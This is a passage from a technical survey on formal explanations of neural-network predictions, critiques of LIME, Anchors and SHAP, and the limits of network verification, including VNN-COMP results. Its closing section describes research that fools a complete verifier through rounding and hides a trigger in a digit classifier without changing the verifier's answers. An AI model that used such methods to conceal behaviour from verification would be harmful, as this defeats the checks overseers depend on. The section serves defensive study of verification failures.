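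They tested the method on networks with up to 14 layers of 50 neurons and limited each image explanation to 10 or 15 minutes. An earlier version that fixed no neurons never finished on networks with more than four layers, while the new version could explain much deeper networks. It was much faster than VeriX on images but slightly slower on a small dataset about heart-attack risk.

On the heart-attack networks, explanations computed with every neuron fixed always covered at least as many inputs as those computed from the full network with the same solver, even though fixing neurons limits explanations to inputs that leave those neurons unchanged. Kolárik and colleagues suggest that the simpler constraints that result from fixing neurons make it easier for interpolation to find a general condition.

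The disadvantage is that the explanations are long formulas that can take up megabytes, compared with kilobytes for those from VeriX. Nobody could read one, so a second program has to show what it covers. For example, given an image of a digit, such a program can compute in a few seconds how far the pixels can be darkened together before the guarantee ends.

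## How do sampling-based explanations fare under a logical check?

Most people who explain predictions use methods such as LIME, SHAP and Anchors, which don't need the model to be written as a logical formula. These methods run the model on many inputs and work from its outputs, so they can handle models far too large for a solver. When a model is small enough to encode as a formula, a solver can test their explanations against every allowed input.

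### What LIME and Anchors promise

LIME's scores don't guarantee that the top few features are enough for the prediction. Anchors returns a rule, which is a stronger claim. If a model predicts that someone earns more than $50,000, the rule might be "white and male". The rule's precision is the probability that the model predicts the same class for a random input that satisfies the rule. In the formal definition in *MAnchors* (2025), the precision must reach a threshold τ with probability at least 1 − δ, and Anchors looks for the qualifying rule that covers the most inputs. The default threshold is 0.95. An abductive explanation allows no exceptions, so its precision is 1.

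*Nothing Else Matters* (2016) describes a forerunner of Anchors that estimates a rule's precision by sampling. The method judges when one candidate condition is reliably better than the others using Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to be from the true one. The inequality implies that about 740 independent samples are enough to estimate a given rule's precision to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. More samples would narrow that margin, but they wouldn't remove the exceptions from a rule whose true precision is 0.95, because such a rule already meets the standard.

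### Do the rules have exceptions?

Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, used a solver to look for exceptions to heuristic explanations. Their smallest example is a model that sorts animals into seven classes, with one tree per class and one test per tree. The model classifies a pit viper as a reptile, and Anchors explained this with the rule "no hair, no milk, no teeth and no fins". A toad also satisfies the rule, but the model classifies it as an amphibian.

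The model's reptile tree tests only whether the animal is venomous, and its amphibian tree tests only whether it has a tail. The pit viper scores 0.0290 for reptile and −0.0547 for amphibian, while the toad scores −0.0445 and 0.0079. Anchors' rule includes neither test but does include hair and teeth, which the model never uses.

The solver can also repair a rule. It runs the deletion algorithm but frees the features outside the rule first, so the result tends to keep much of the original. For the pit viper, it gave "no feathers, no milk, a backbone, no fins, no legs and a tail". Under these conditions, every other class scores below −0.05, so the model predicts reptile even if the animal isn't venomous.

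For the main experiment, Ignatiev and colleagues trained boosted ensembles on five datasets, with 50 trees of depth 3 per class. They explained the prediction for every distinct row and used the solver to search for an input that fits the explanation but gets a different class. LIME requires the user to specify how many features to return, so they used the size of an abductive explanation they had already computed.

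| Dataset | Rows | LIME: has exceptions | LIME: exact and minimal | Anchors: has exceptions | Anchors: exact and minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 5,579 | 61.3% | 30.8% | 80.5% | 17.9% |
| Lending | 4,414 | 24.0% | 75.6% | 3.0% | 97.0% |
| Recidivism | 3,696 | 94.1% | 1.3% | 99.4% | 0.2% |
| Compas (reoffending) | 778 | 71.9% | 7.5% | 84.4% | 13.9% |
| German (credit) | 1,000 | 85.3% | 0.1% | 99.7% | 0.1% |

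The remaining explanations had no exceptions but included at least one unnecessary feature.

The length of the explanations accounts for much of the difference between datasets. On the lending data, the repaired or refined explanations averaged 1.4 features, so a short rule was often enough. On the German credit data, they averaged 9.0 features out of 21, and the smallest possible ones averaged 6.3. Anchors' rules averaged 2.2 features there, which is rarely enough to be sufficient, however many samples Anchors draws.

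On the German data, 99.7% of the rules have at least one exception. This figure doesn't measure the share of inputs on which the rules fail, because a single exception puts a rule in the "has exceptions" column, even if no real person has that combination of feature values.

Checking an explanation took less than 0.2 seconds on average for four of the datasets and 1.3 seconds for the German data, where repairing one took about 8 seconds.

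### How many exceptions are there?

Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting*, measured how often Anchors' rules fail. They trained binarised networks with about 25 neurons per layer on the adult, lending and recidivism data, and translated each network into a SAT formula. They then added the rule to the formula and counted all the solutions, then only those with the predicted class. The second count divided by the first is the rule's precision when every combination of feature values is equally likely.

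Exact counting was not feasible even for these small networks, so they used an approximate counter. It adds random constraints that each remove about half of the solutions, counts the few that remain, and doubles that count once for each constraint.

For 300 inputs per dataset, Anchors reported an average precision of about 0.99. The counts gave much lower figures:

| Dataset | Average gap, all inputs | Average gap, inputs near the original |
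|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| Recidivism | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Lending | 0.13 | 0.08 |

"Near" here means that an input satisfies the rule and differs from the original in at most half of the other features.

The gap of 0.34 probably arises because the two methods measure precision over different inputs. Too few samples can't plausibly explain it, since several hundred would normally reveal a gap that large. Anchors builds its altered inputs from the data, so common values appear often, while the counter weights all combinations equally, however rare. Narodytska and colleagues point out that ordinary sampling could efficiently estimate precision over unrestricted inputs, so drawing combinations uniformly would have revealed the same gap without any logic. The counter becomes useful when the inputs must also meet other conditions, such as being close to the original, which random draws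 may seldom satisfy.

The counts are not proofs either, because the counter guarantees only that each count is within a factor of 1.8 of the truth with 80% probability, which is too weak to establish a gap of 0.13. Narodytska and colleagues relied on earlier tests in which the typical error was about 4%. *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* (2025) has since introduced a counter that handles binarised neurons directly and produces certificates that a separate program can check.

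### How SHAP divides up a prediction

SHAP's scores approximate Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing the winnings of a game among its players. For SHAP, the players are features. Let v(S) be the model's average output when the features in S keep their values from the input and the others vary. If there are n features, the score of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

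where the sum runs over every set S that doesn't contain i. This has a simpler reading. Fix the features one at a time in a random order, and record how much the average output changes when it is i's turn. The score is the mean of that change over all orders.

The scores add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) notes that, for a given v, Shapley's formula is the only one that has this property, treats interchangeable features equally, gives 0 to a feature that never changes any average, and, when two games are added together, gives each feature the sum of its scores in the two games. These properties are a large part of SHAP's appeal.

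### A high score for an irrelevant feature

Huang and Marques-Silva argued in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) that even exact Shapley values can mislead. They call a feature relevant if it appears in at least one abductive explanation of the prediction, and irrelevant otherwise.

*Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) includes an example with four features that can each be 0 or 1. The model outputs 1 when x₁ is 0 and exactly one of x₂, x₃ and x₄ is 1, and outputs 0 otherwise. At the input (0, 0, 0, 0), the output is 0, and holding x₂, x₃ and x₄ at 0 guarantees that output whatever x₁ is. No other minimal set of features does, so {x₂, x₃, x₄} is the only abductive explanation and x₁ is irrelevant.

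With nothing fixed, 3 of the 16 possible inputs give 1, so the average output is 3/16. Fixing x₁ at 0 leaves eight inputs, of which the same three give 1, so the average rises to 3/8. The change is 3/16. The other changes follow in the same way:

| Turn in the order | Average change from fixing x₁ | Average change from fixing x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| First | 3/16 | 1/16 |
| Second | 1/4 | 1/24 |
| Third | 1/4 | −1/12 |
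| Last | 0 | −1/2 |
| **Score (mean of the four)** | **0.1719** | **−0.1198** |

By symmetry, x₃ and x₄ have the same score as x₂. The irrelevant feature therefore has the largest score in absolute size.

A defender of SHAP could argue that the sign of x₁'s score is right. The score is positive, which means that x₁ = 0 pushes the output towards 1, away from the prediction, and on average it does. Marques-Silva and Huang reply that x₁ plays no part either in keeping the prediction at 0 or in changing it, which slightly overstates the case. If x₁ were 1, the output would be 0 whatever the other features were, so the prediction can change only because x₁ = 0. The score reflects a real effect of x₁, but that effect is not a reason for the prediction, and anyone who ranks features by absolute score will put x₁ first.

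The signs of the scores don't show which feature matters in an example from *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026). The model has two features and outputs 1 whenever x₁ is 1. When x₁ is 0, it outputs −0.5 if x₂ is 0 and 1.5 if x₂ is 1. At the input (1, 1), holding x₁ at 1 fixes the output, so x₂ makes no difference. The average output is 0.75 with nothing fixed, 1 with x₁ fixed, 1.25 with x₂ fixed and 1 with both fixed. Fixing x₁ first raises the average by 0.25 and fixing it second lowers it by 0.25, so its score, the average of these changes, is 0. The score for x₂ is 0.25.

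The two changes cancel because of the outputs at x₁ = 0, which don't affect whether x₁ = 1 is sufficient. Adjusting the outputs in such regions can produce almost any scores. The problem also occurs in continuous models, and *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) gives similar examples using continuous models whose output can change only at a limited rate.

### How common are such cases?

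Marques-Silva and Huang computed exact scores for all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes-no features, at each of the 16 possible inputs. The last column below shows their counts divided by the total number of predictions, about 1.05 million.

| Case | Functions where it occurs | Predictions where it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a non-zero score | 99.7% | 74.6% |
| An irrelevant feature outscores a relevant one | 61.7% | 10.0% |
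| The same, and both scores have the same sign | 11.7% | 1.1% |
| A relevant feature scores 0 | 11.9% | 4.1% |
| An irrelevant feature has the highest score | 1.9% | 0.2% |

Scores are compared by absolute value. The share of functions is higher than the share of predictions because a function counts if even one of its 16 inputs is bad. The worked example with x₁ is an instance of the rarest case in the table.

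Neither column shows how often these cases occur in practice. Most four-variable functions are patternless tables of zeros and ones that do not resemble the classifiers a bank would deploy. Huang and Marques-Silva acknowledge in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) that critics may want counterexamples from practical classifiers. Their paper *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that, for any number of variables, there are Boolean functions in which irrelevant features outscore relevant ones, but it does not show that training tends to produce such functions.

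### Approximation errors and a different question

Some of SHAP's errors do come from approximation. Calculating its scores exactly requires covering every set of features, and *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that this calculation is NP-hard in general. Thirty features already form more than a billion sets, so the tool estimates the scores. Marques-Silva and Huang report that in their experiments these estimates had little or no correlation with the exact scores. Better estimation could correct this, but it would bring the tool closer to exact scores like the 0 for x₁ above.

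Scores also depend on which inputs the average covers. *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (2025) uses the model x₁ − x₂² and a person with x₂ = 4. The score for x₂ is the population average of x₂² minus this person's value of x₂², which is 16. If x₂ is spread evenly between 2 and 5, the average is 13 and the score is −3. If the range is 2 to 8, the average is 28 and the score is +12. The sign changes even though the model and the person are the same, and raising x₂ would lower the output in both cases. Taking more samples would not resolve the difference, because each score is correct for its own population.

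This supports the main reply to the critics, that attribution measures differences from an average. In a linear model with independent features, a feature's score is its weight multiplied by the difference between its value and the average value. An applicant with an average income gets a score of 0 for income, even if income has the largest weight in the model and a slightly lower income would have led to a refusal. The score correctly describes what sets this applicant apart from the others, but it is useless to an applicant who asks whether their income would have to change.

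Even "the average" is ambiguous when features are correlated. Suppose a model uses only income, and people with more education tend to earn more. An interventional score varies education independently of income and gives it 0. A conditional score uses the model's expected output given someone's education, and may give education a large value. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends interventional scores for debugging and conditional scores for measuring predictive importance in the observed data, and says authors should state which one they computed. The counterexamples above assume independent features, so they apply to both.

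Researchers outside the small group of critics who work on formal explanations have reached related conclusions. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that a class of methods including SHAP can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves, for example when the aim is to find spurious features or to advise someone on how to change a decision. They recommend first defining what the user wants to know. Running the model repeatedly on suitable inputs can then work better than a complicated attribution method. This is still sampling, which suggests that much of the trouble comes from using samples to estimate the wrong quantity.

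Létoffé and colleagues quote a 2025 defence of SHAP, which argues that the method has proved effective and contributed to discoveries published in leading journals, and notes that the original paper has more than 34,000 citations. They answer that popularity doesn't establish rigour, and that researchers should reassess the most significant conclusions drawn with SHAP. A scientist who uses SHAP to choose which variable to test can check the result by experiment, but a refused loan applicant usually has no such check. Neither the citations nor the counterexamples measure how often people make worse decisions after reading SHAP scores.

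### Scores based on sufficiency

Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game*, no longer blame Shapley values themselves. They trace the fault to the game, meaning the choice of v, and replace the average output with a test of sufficiency:

v(S) = 1 if S is sufficient for the prediction, and 0 otherwise

A feature now gets credit in each order where fixing it makes the prediction certain. In the four-feature example, this happens when the last of x₂, x₃ and x₄ is fixed. Each is the last of the three in a third of the orders, so each scores 1/3 and x₁ scores 0. In the two-feature example, x₁ scores 1 and x₂ scores 0. For the refused applicant in the voting-forest example, income alone or debt alone was sufficient, so each scores 1/2.

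Political scientists have measured voting power in this way since 1954, by counting how often a voter turns a losing coalition into a winning one. The new scores also work for classes without numerical values, such as "reptile" and "amphibian", where outputs can't be meaningfully averaged.

But they leave out information that some users want. They have no sign, and they ignore how often a feature matters. A feature that has to stay fixed only to exclude one input in a million can score as highly as one that affects half of all inputs. *Shapley Revisited* (2025), a paper about explaining answers to database queries, takes up the same criticism of SHAP and suggests other measures derived from the Shapley value as possible remedies.

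Computing the new scores exactly is also hard, so the tool nuSHAP samples random orders of the features. The experiments used settings meant to keep the error to at most 0.0015 with 98.5% probability. The estimate for an irrelevant feature is exactly 0 however many orders the tool samples, because fixing such a feature never turns an insufficient set into a sufficient one.

That guarantee requires a correct test of sufficiency, but nuSHAP needs so many tests that correct ones are too slow for complex models. For those models, it counts a set of features as sufficient if no input in a stored sample matches the explained input on those features but gets a different prediction. An insufficient set can therefore look sufficient if the sample contains no counterexample. This problem can become severe when there are many features, because few stored inputs may match on even a small set.

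Létoffé and colleagues compared SHAP and nuSHAP on eleven datasets, using SHAP's sampled inputs for both. They measured how well the two tools' top five features agreed on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.84 for a small dataset of iris flowers and about 0.7 for a six-feature logic function, but less than 0.1 for an insurance dataset with 85 features and 0.0 for handwritten digits. They conclude that there is essentially no correlation, which is too strong for the small datasets. The rankings for the digits clearly disagree, but the comparison can't show which pixels the network's predictions depend on, because nuSHAP tested sufficiency only on SHAP's samples.

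## How large a model can be verified, and what sets the limit?

In the 2025 verification competition, the best tool settled every question about an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but only 62.5% of the questions about two vision transformers with about 70,000 parameters each. The number of parameters is therefore a poor guide to what a verifier can handle.

### Networks that encode logic puzzles

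Katz and colleagues' proof that verification is NP-complete relies, like Bollig's, on turning any 3-SAT problem (a SAT problem with three literals per clause) into a question about a ReLU network. So a fast method for verifying every ReLU network would also solve every 3-SAT problem quickly.

One competition benchmark, SAT ReLU, consists entirely of networks built this way. Kaulen and colleagues explain that for a formula with v variables and c clauses, the network has v inputs between 0 and 1, a hidden layer of c + 2v ReLUs, and two outputs. Bollig's expressions for clauses and variables are enough to build one:

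- The first output, y₁, is 1 minus the sum of one neuron per clause, ReLU(1 − s), where s is the sum of the clause's literals and "not r" counts as 1 − r. With inputs of 0 or 1, it reaches 1 only if every clause is true.
- The second output, y₂, is v/2 minus the sum of two neurons per variable r, ReLU(r − 0.5) and ReLU(0.5 − r). It is 0 if every input is 0 or 1 and positive otherwise.

An input with y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 0 exists exactly when the formula is satisfiable. Verification is also no harder than other NP-complete problems, because given the right on-off pattern for the ReLUs, one linear program can confirm that a counterexample exists.

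The second output is needed to rule out fractional inputs. If every input is 0.5, the literals in each clause add up to 1.5, so y₁ is 1 whatever the formula is. Bound propagation without splitting also fails at this input. When r is 0.5, both of its neurons output 0, but their upper lines allow each to be 0.25, enough to bring y₂ to 0. The relaxed constraints therefore have a solution for every 3-SAT formula, and a verifier needs splits or extra inequalities to prove a formula unsatisfiable.

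The benchmark contains 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable random formulas with up to 100 variables and 500 clauses, so its networks have at most 700 hidden neurons. In 2025, three tools solved all 100 problems. PyRAT found solutions for all 50 satisfiable formulas but proved only 9 of the others unsatisfiable. NP-completeness concerns the worst case as networks grow, so it doesn't rule out fast answers at this size or on the networks that training usually produces.

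### After the Exponential Time Hypothesis

NP-completeness doesn't establish how slow the worst case must be. The Exponential Time Hypothesis would give a bound. It conjectures that the time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. If it holds, even formulas with a fixed number of clauses per variable take exponential time. The construction that encodes SAT in ReLU networks turns these formulas into networks whose size is proportional to the number of variables, so verifying at least some networks would take time exponential in the number of neurons.

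In October 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the hypothesis. Anthropic's paper, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, presents an algorithm whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than the number of variables, n. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that OpenAI's version came with a machine-checked proof and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. This removes the support for lower bounds that assumed the hypothesis, including the one for verification above.

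Verification is still NP-complete, and whether P equals NP is an open question. An algorithm can be faster than exponential and still much slower than polynomial. But the reason for thinking that complete verifiers can never avoid exponential time no longer holds. Vorobyov and Ilyushin wrote in June 2026 that a complete verifier must use branch and bound that is exponential in the worst case. NP-completeness alone does not imply this.

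The new algorithms don't automatically give a faster verifier. A verifier can already settle any property of a network with N ReLUs by trying every on-off pattern, which takes about 2ᴺ linear programs. To use a 3-SAT algorithm instead, it would have to express the network's arithmetic as clauses, which requires many extra variables. If the resulting formula had N² variables, even an algorithm that took only 2^√n steps for n variables would take 2ᴺ steps, which is no improvement. We can also infer little about a network with 300 ReLUs from a result about how running time grows. The results of the 2026 competition don't reflect any method based on the refutation, which came three months later.

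### What the competition measures

VNN-COMP has compared verifiers every year since 2020. Research groups and companies propose benchmarks, which are sets of related instances. Each instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and the limits within a benchmark normally total at most six hours. The organisers run all the tools on cloud machines of equal cost. A benchmark enters the regular track if at least half of the participants vote for it, and the extended track otherwise. The tool with the most points on a benchmark gets a score of 100 and the others get scores in proportion to their points, so a benchmark with 12 instances counts as much as one with 1,080.

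The table shows how α,β-CROWN, the winner in 2025, performed on eight benchmarks from the two tracks. An instance counts as settled if the tool proved the property or found a counterexample.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 125 of 200 |
| Fully connected image classifiers (CORA) | 575,000–1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | 153 of 180 |
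| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 129 of 200 |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 175 of 200 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000–67 million | 2 | 32 of 32 |
| Image generators (cGAN) | 500,000–68 million | 5 | 21 of 21 |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |

These shares do not measure how often a verifier would succeed on randomly chosen images. For the CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and transformer benchmarks, the designers removed images for which simple bound propagation already proved robustness, to make the problems harder. For the transformers, they also removed images for which an attack found a counterexample.

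Progress is clearest on ACAS Xu. When Katz and colleagues first studied its properties in 2017, some checks took days and others never finished. In 2025, three tools settled all 186 instances with a limit of 116 seconds each, though on newer hardware.

### The results from 2026

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on the competition held in Lisbon in July 2026. The regular track grew from 16 benchmarks to 24, partly because it now included the vision transformers and VGG-16. The leading tools in that track were:

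| Tool | Score in 2025 (maximum 1,600) | Settled in 2025 (of 2,699) | Score in 2026 (maximum 2,400) | Settled in 2026 (of 3,373) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,567 | 2,575 | 2,344 | 3,164 |
| Vibecheck | – | – | 2,279 | 3,108 |
| PyRAT | 1,228 | 2,092 | 1,814 | 2,679 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430 | 2,437 | 1,726 | 2,637 |

α,β-CROWN won again and settled 94% of the instances. Vibecheck, which came a close second, was new. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool, by combining mostly familiar techniques such as bound propagation, mixed-integer programming and branch and bound on a GPU.

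It is hard to tell how much the tools improved in a year. On the CIFAR-100 benchmark, α,β-CROWN settled 160 of 200 instances, up from 129. But NeuralSAT's count also rose, from 112 to 137, and both competition reports list the same version of its code. If that is right, much of the increase may come from an easier selection of images. One idea Ladner and colleagues list for future competitions is to include benchmarks designed to track progress from year to year.

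The 2026 competition also showed that, on its benchmarks, a simple attack finds most of the counterexamples that any tool finds, but most of the proofs require more than one pass of bound propagation. Konstantin Kaulen entered a deliberately basic tool, SuperSimple, which runs an attack, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, and never splits a problem into cases. Running without a GPU, it found 1,007 counterexamples, compared with 1,182 for α,β-CROWN, but produced only 544 proofs, compared with 1,982.

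### Why parameter count misleads

A parameter is a constant in the formula, and multiplying by constants is easy. The difficulty comes from the unstable neurons.

ReluSplitter, a program by Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen, makes a network's properties harder to prove by adding unstable neurons without changing the function the network computes. For example, suppose a neuron's weighted sum z ranges from 1 to 3, so the neuron is always on and outputs z. But z also equals 2 + ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z), and both of these ReLUs are unstable because z can be above or below 2. The 2025 competition used a benchmark of original and rewritten problems with at most 625,000 parameters. α,β-CROWN settled 171 of the 220 instances, and the next best tool settled 77.

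The number of inputs matters because a verifier can split the input region instead of the neurons. Halving the range of each input gives 32 pieces for a network with five inputs, but more than 10⁹²⁴ for a colour photograph with 3,072 values. This explains how verifiers can handle image generators with up to 68 million parameters. The generator takes a distance and four noise values and draws a vehicle at that distance. A second network estimates the distance from the picture, and the verifier checks that the estimate stays close to the requested distance. The input region therefore has only five dimensions, even though the picture has thousands of pixels. The lattice networks have only two inputs, and most of their weights are zero, so verifying them is less impressive than their parameter count suggests.

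VGG-16 has 150,528 inputs, but some of the benchmark's properties allow only a few of them to change. The network's first layer applies 64 filters, each covering a square of three by three pixels. If one pixel away from the edge changes, it can affect at most 576 of the roughly 3.2 million neurons in that layer, and the rest stay constant. Other properties allow every pixel to change. The perfect result on all 18 properties shows that verifying a network this large is possible, but it doesn't show that most questions about VGG-16 can be answered.

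A larger radius makes more neurons unstable. In the two-neuron network from earlier, the weighted sums at the point (0.5, 0.1) are x₁ + x₂ = 0.6 and x₁ − x₂ = 0.4. If each input can move by ε, each sum can move by 2ε. Both neurons are stable while ε is below 0.2, one is unstable between 0.2 and 0.3, and both are unstable beyond that. Many impressive results involve very small regions. MetaRoom, a benchmark for robots that recognise indoor objects, has networks with up to 7.4 million parameters. α,β-CROWN settled 99 of its 100 instances in 2025, but the properties concern camera movements on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre.

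Depth also makes verification harder because errors in the bounds compound across layers. Vorobyov and Ilyushin note that the width of interval bounds can grow like ρᵏ over k layers, where ρ describes how much a layer stretches its input when all its weights are made positive. If ρ is 3, ten layers can widen an interval by a factor of about 59,000. CROWN reduces this growth but still adds some error at every unstable neuron.

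The vision transformers have only two or three layers, but attention is harder to bound than a ReLU. Their designers made them easier to verify by reducing the number of layers and attention heads and replacing layer normalisation with batch normalisation. The networks classify only about 60% of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly. When each colour value could change by at most 1/255, α,β-CROWN still could not settle 75 of the 200 instances within 100 seconds each.

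### Training networks to be verifiable

Another way to prove more properties is to change how the network is trained. Certified training uses guaranteed bounds in the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce. One such method, MTL-IBP, combines two losses:

(1 − w) × L_attack + w × L_interval

L_attack is the loss on a nearby input found by an attack, which may underestimate the worst case because a better attack might exist. L_interval is the loss calculated from interval bounds, which may overestimate the worst case because the bounds are loose. Training can reduce L_interval only by tightening the bounds, so a larger weight w on it produces a network that is easier to verify but usually less accurate.

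Kaulen trained six networks this way for a new benchmark in the 2026 competition. He then ran α,β-CROWN on all 10,000 test images for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the network classifies correctly and that the verifier proves robust:

| Dataset and radius | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
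| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard width | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard width | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard width | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

Ladner and colleagues describe these networks as state of the art. The best CIFAR-10 figures are well above the 46% and 20% in Jia and Rinard's 2020 comparison. The networks are still less accurate than ordinary classifiers, which have exceeded 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for more than a decade. Training for the smaller radius lowers accuracy by several percentage points. Training for the larger radius, 8/255, lowers it by more than thirty, and the resulting network has a guarantee for only about a third of the photographs.

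The table shows fewer undecided images at 8/255 than at 2/255, even though a larger radius makes verification harder for any given network. The networks differ between the two radii, and those trained for the larger one probably had to become much easier to bound, which would also help explain their low accuracy.

The undecided images could change which network ranks as more robust. At 2/255, the standard network has a certified accuracy of 66.0%, against 60.3% for the wide network. If all the undecided images turned out to be robust, these figures would rise to 72.6% and 74.6%. The wide network might therefore be both more accurate and more robust, but finding out would require a stronger verifier. Across all six networks, 2,994 images remained undecided. At 1,000 seconds each, they took almost 35 days of computing.

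The competition benchmark consists of 60 images from this experiment, including 18 that α,β-CROWN had failed to settle within 1,000 seconds. In the competition, α,β-CROWN settled 38 of the 60, and Vibecheck settled 33.

### Memory

The weights of VGG-16 take up about 0.55 gigabytes, and the GPUs that most teams chose for the competition have 24 gigabytes of memory. But bound propagation needs memory for much more than the weights. CROWN also stores matrices of coefficients that link the quantity being bounded to the neurons in each layer, and it usually processes many inputs or cases at once.

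Vorobyov and Ilyushin measured memory use on a network with one very wide hidden layer, whose weights take up about 4 gigabytes. Computing CROWN bounds around 2,048 inputs at once took almost 27 gigabytes. They then tried two methods that developers use to train large models on several GPUs.

Tensor parallelism splits both the weights and the coefficient matrices across GPUs. With two GPUs, it halved peak memory per GPU to 13.5 gigabytes. To avoid constant communication between the GPUs, this implementation uses interval bounds for some neurons, but in deeper networks these quickly become too loose to be useful.

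The other method, fully sharded data parallelism, divides only the weights. Each GPU collects the missing parts of a layer's weights before working on that layer and deletes them afterwards. The bounds are bit-for-bit identical to those from a single GPU. On wide fully connected networks, the method reduced memory use before the calculation by 80–90%, but peak memory during it by only 34–39%. Vorobyov and Ilyushin also used the method to complete a proof for the larger of the two CIFAR-100 networks.

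Vorobyov and Ilyushin's main finding is that the adjustable slopes of α-CROWN, rather than the weights, take up most of the memory once branch and bound begins. All the cases in the tree share one copy of the weights, but each case needs its own slopes. With 10,000 neurons and 100,000 cases, one slope per neuron in each case would take up 4 gigabytes, and α-CROWN can use different slopes for each quantity it bounds. Dividing the weights between more GPUs therefore helps fit a larger network into memory, but does much less to increase the number of cases a verifier can process at once. They suggest that future work on using several GPUs should concentrate on the slopes.

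Even so, if each additional split doubles the number of cases, doubling the hardware pays for only one more level of the tree.

### Why explanations have not kept up

Since 2017, verifiers have progressed from handling networks with 300 ReLUs to handling image classifiers with millions of parameters. These advances have done little for abductive explanations that hold over the whole input range, which accounts for the lack of progress since 2019 that Marques-Silva describes.

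The main reason is the size of the region. When a few hundred pixels can take any value from black to white, the region contains a huge variety of images, and most neurons are likely to be unstable. Certified training helps little because it tightens the bounds only within a small radius. The competition's benchmark on safety certificates for control systems includes properties that cover a whole input space, and α,β-CROWN settled all 12 of them in both years. But those networks have between two and six inputs and at most about 4,000 parameters.

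An explanation also requires many solver calls, up to one for each of the 3,072 values in a colour photograph. If each call took 100 seconds, the competition's time limit for CIFAR-100, explaining a single prediction would take more than three and a half days.

If an explanation only has to hold within a small distance of the input, the region to check is small, and any improvement in robustness verification can carry over to it. Marques-Silva describes such explanations as the alternative researchers have pursued in recent years.

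## How can a proved property still fail in use?

A verifier proves a property of a formula, but users rely on a program running on a chip. The system can fail despite a correct proof if the program doesn't compute exactly what the formula describes. It can also fail because the property usually only approximates what users care about and may leave out something important. Finally, a bug in the verifier can make the proof itself invalid.

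### Rounding

Most verifiers treat a network as a function on exact real numbers. Computers store numbers with limited precision and round after each operation, so a result can depend on the order of the operations. In the 32-bit format that the main machine-learning libraries use by default, neighbouring numbers around 100,000,000 are 8 apart. Working from left to right, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 therefore gives 0, while 100,000,000 − 100,000,000 + 1 gives 1. Some chips use 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, which round more coarsely. According to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), the differences between exact and rounded arithmetic are large enough to invalidate many of the safety proofs that verifiers produce.

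A property proved with a comfortable margin usually still holds despite rounding errors, so Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, looked for cases with almost no margin. They used MIPVerify, the complete verifier that Tjeng and colleagues built on their mixed-integer encoding. Starting from 32 digits and 32 colour photographs, they adjusted the brightness of each image until MIPVerify could only just prove it robust. They then searched the allowed region for an image that the running network misclassified, and repeated this for five ways of computing a convolution on ordinary processors and GPUs. They found one in 82 of the 320 attempts, including half of the 64 against a GPU method that is faster than the others but rounds less accurately.

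Jia and Rinard chose images at the edge of what the verifier could prove, so their result doesn't mean that a quarter of all proofs are false. But a complete verifier's "proved" is unreliable at that edge, where an adversary would look. CROWN, an incomplete verifier, was harder to fool. It proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original digits but none of the adjusted ones, because its loose bounds succeed only when there is margin to spare. Jia and Rinard could still fool CROWN when they were free to design the network.

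Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) studied that situation in more detail in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, imagining a supplier who submits a network for certification. They designed networks for which rounding inside the verifier hid part of the network's behaviour. MIPVerify reported that no counterexample existed with each of three optimisation programs, although the network did produce the other class when run. They also showed how to add a hidden trigger to a digit classifier without changing the verifier's answers. Slightly perturbing the weights defeats this attack, but they expect others are possible.

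### Making the proof match the program

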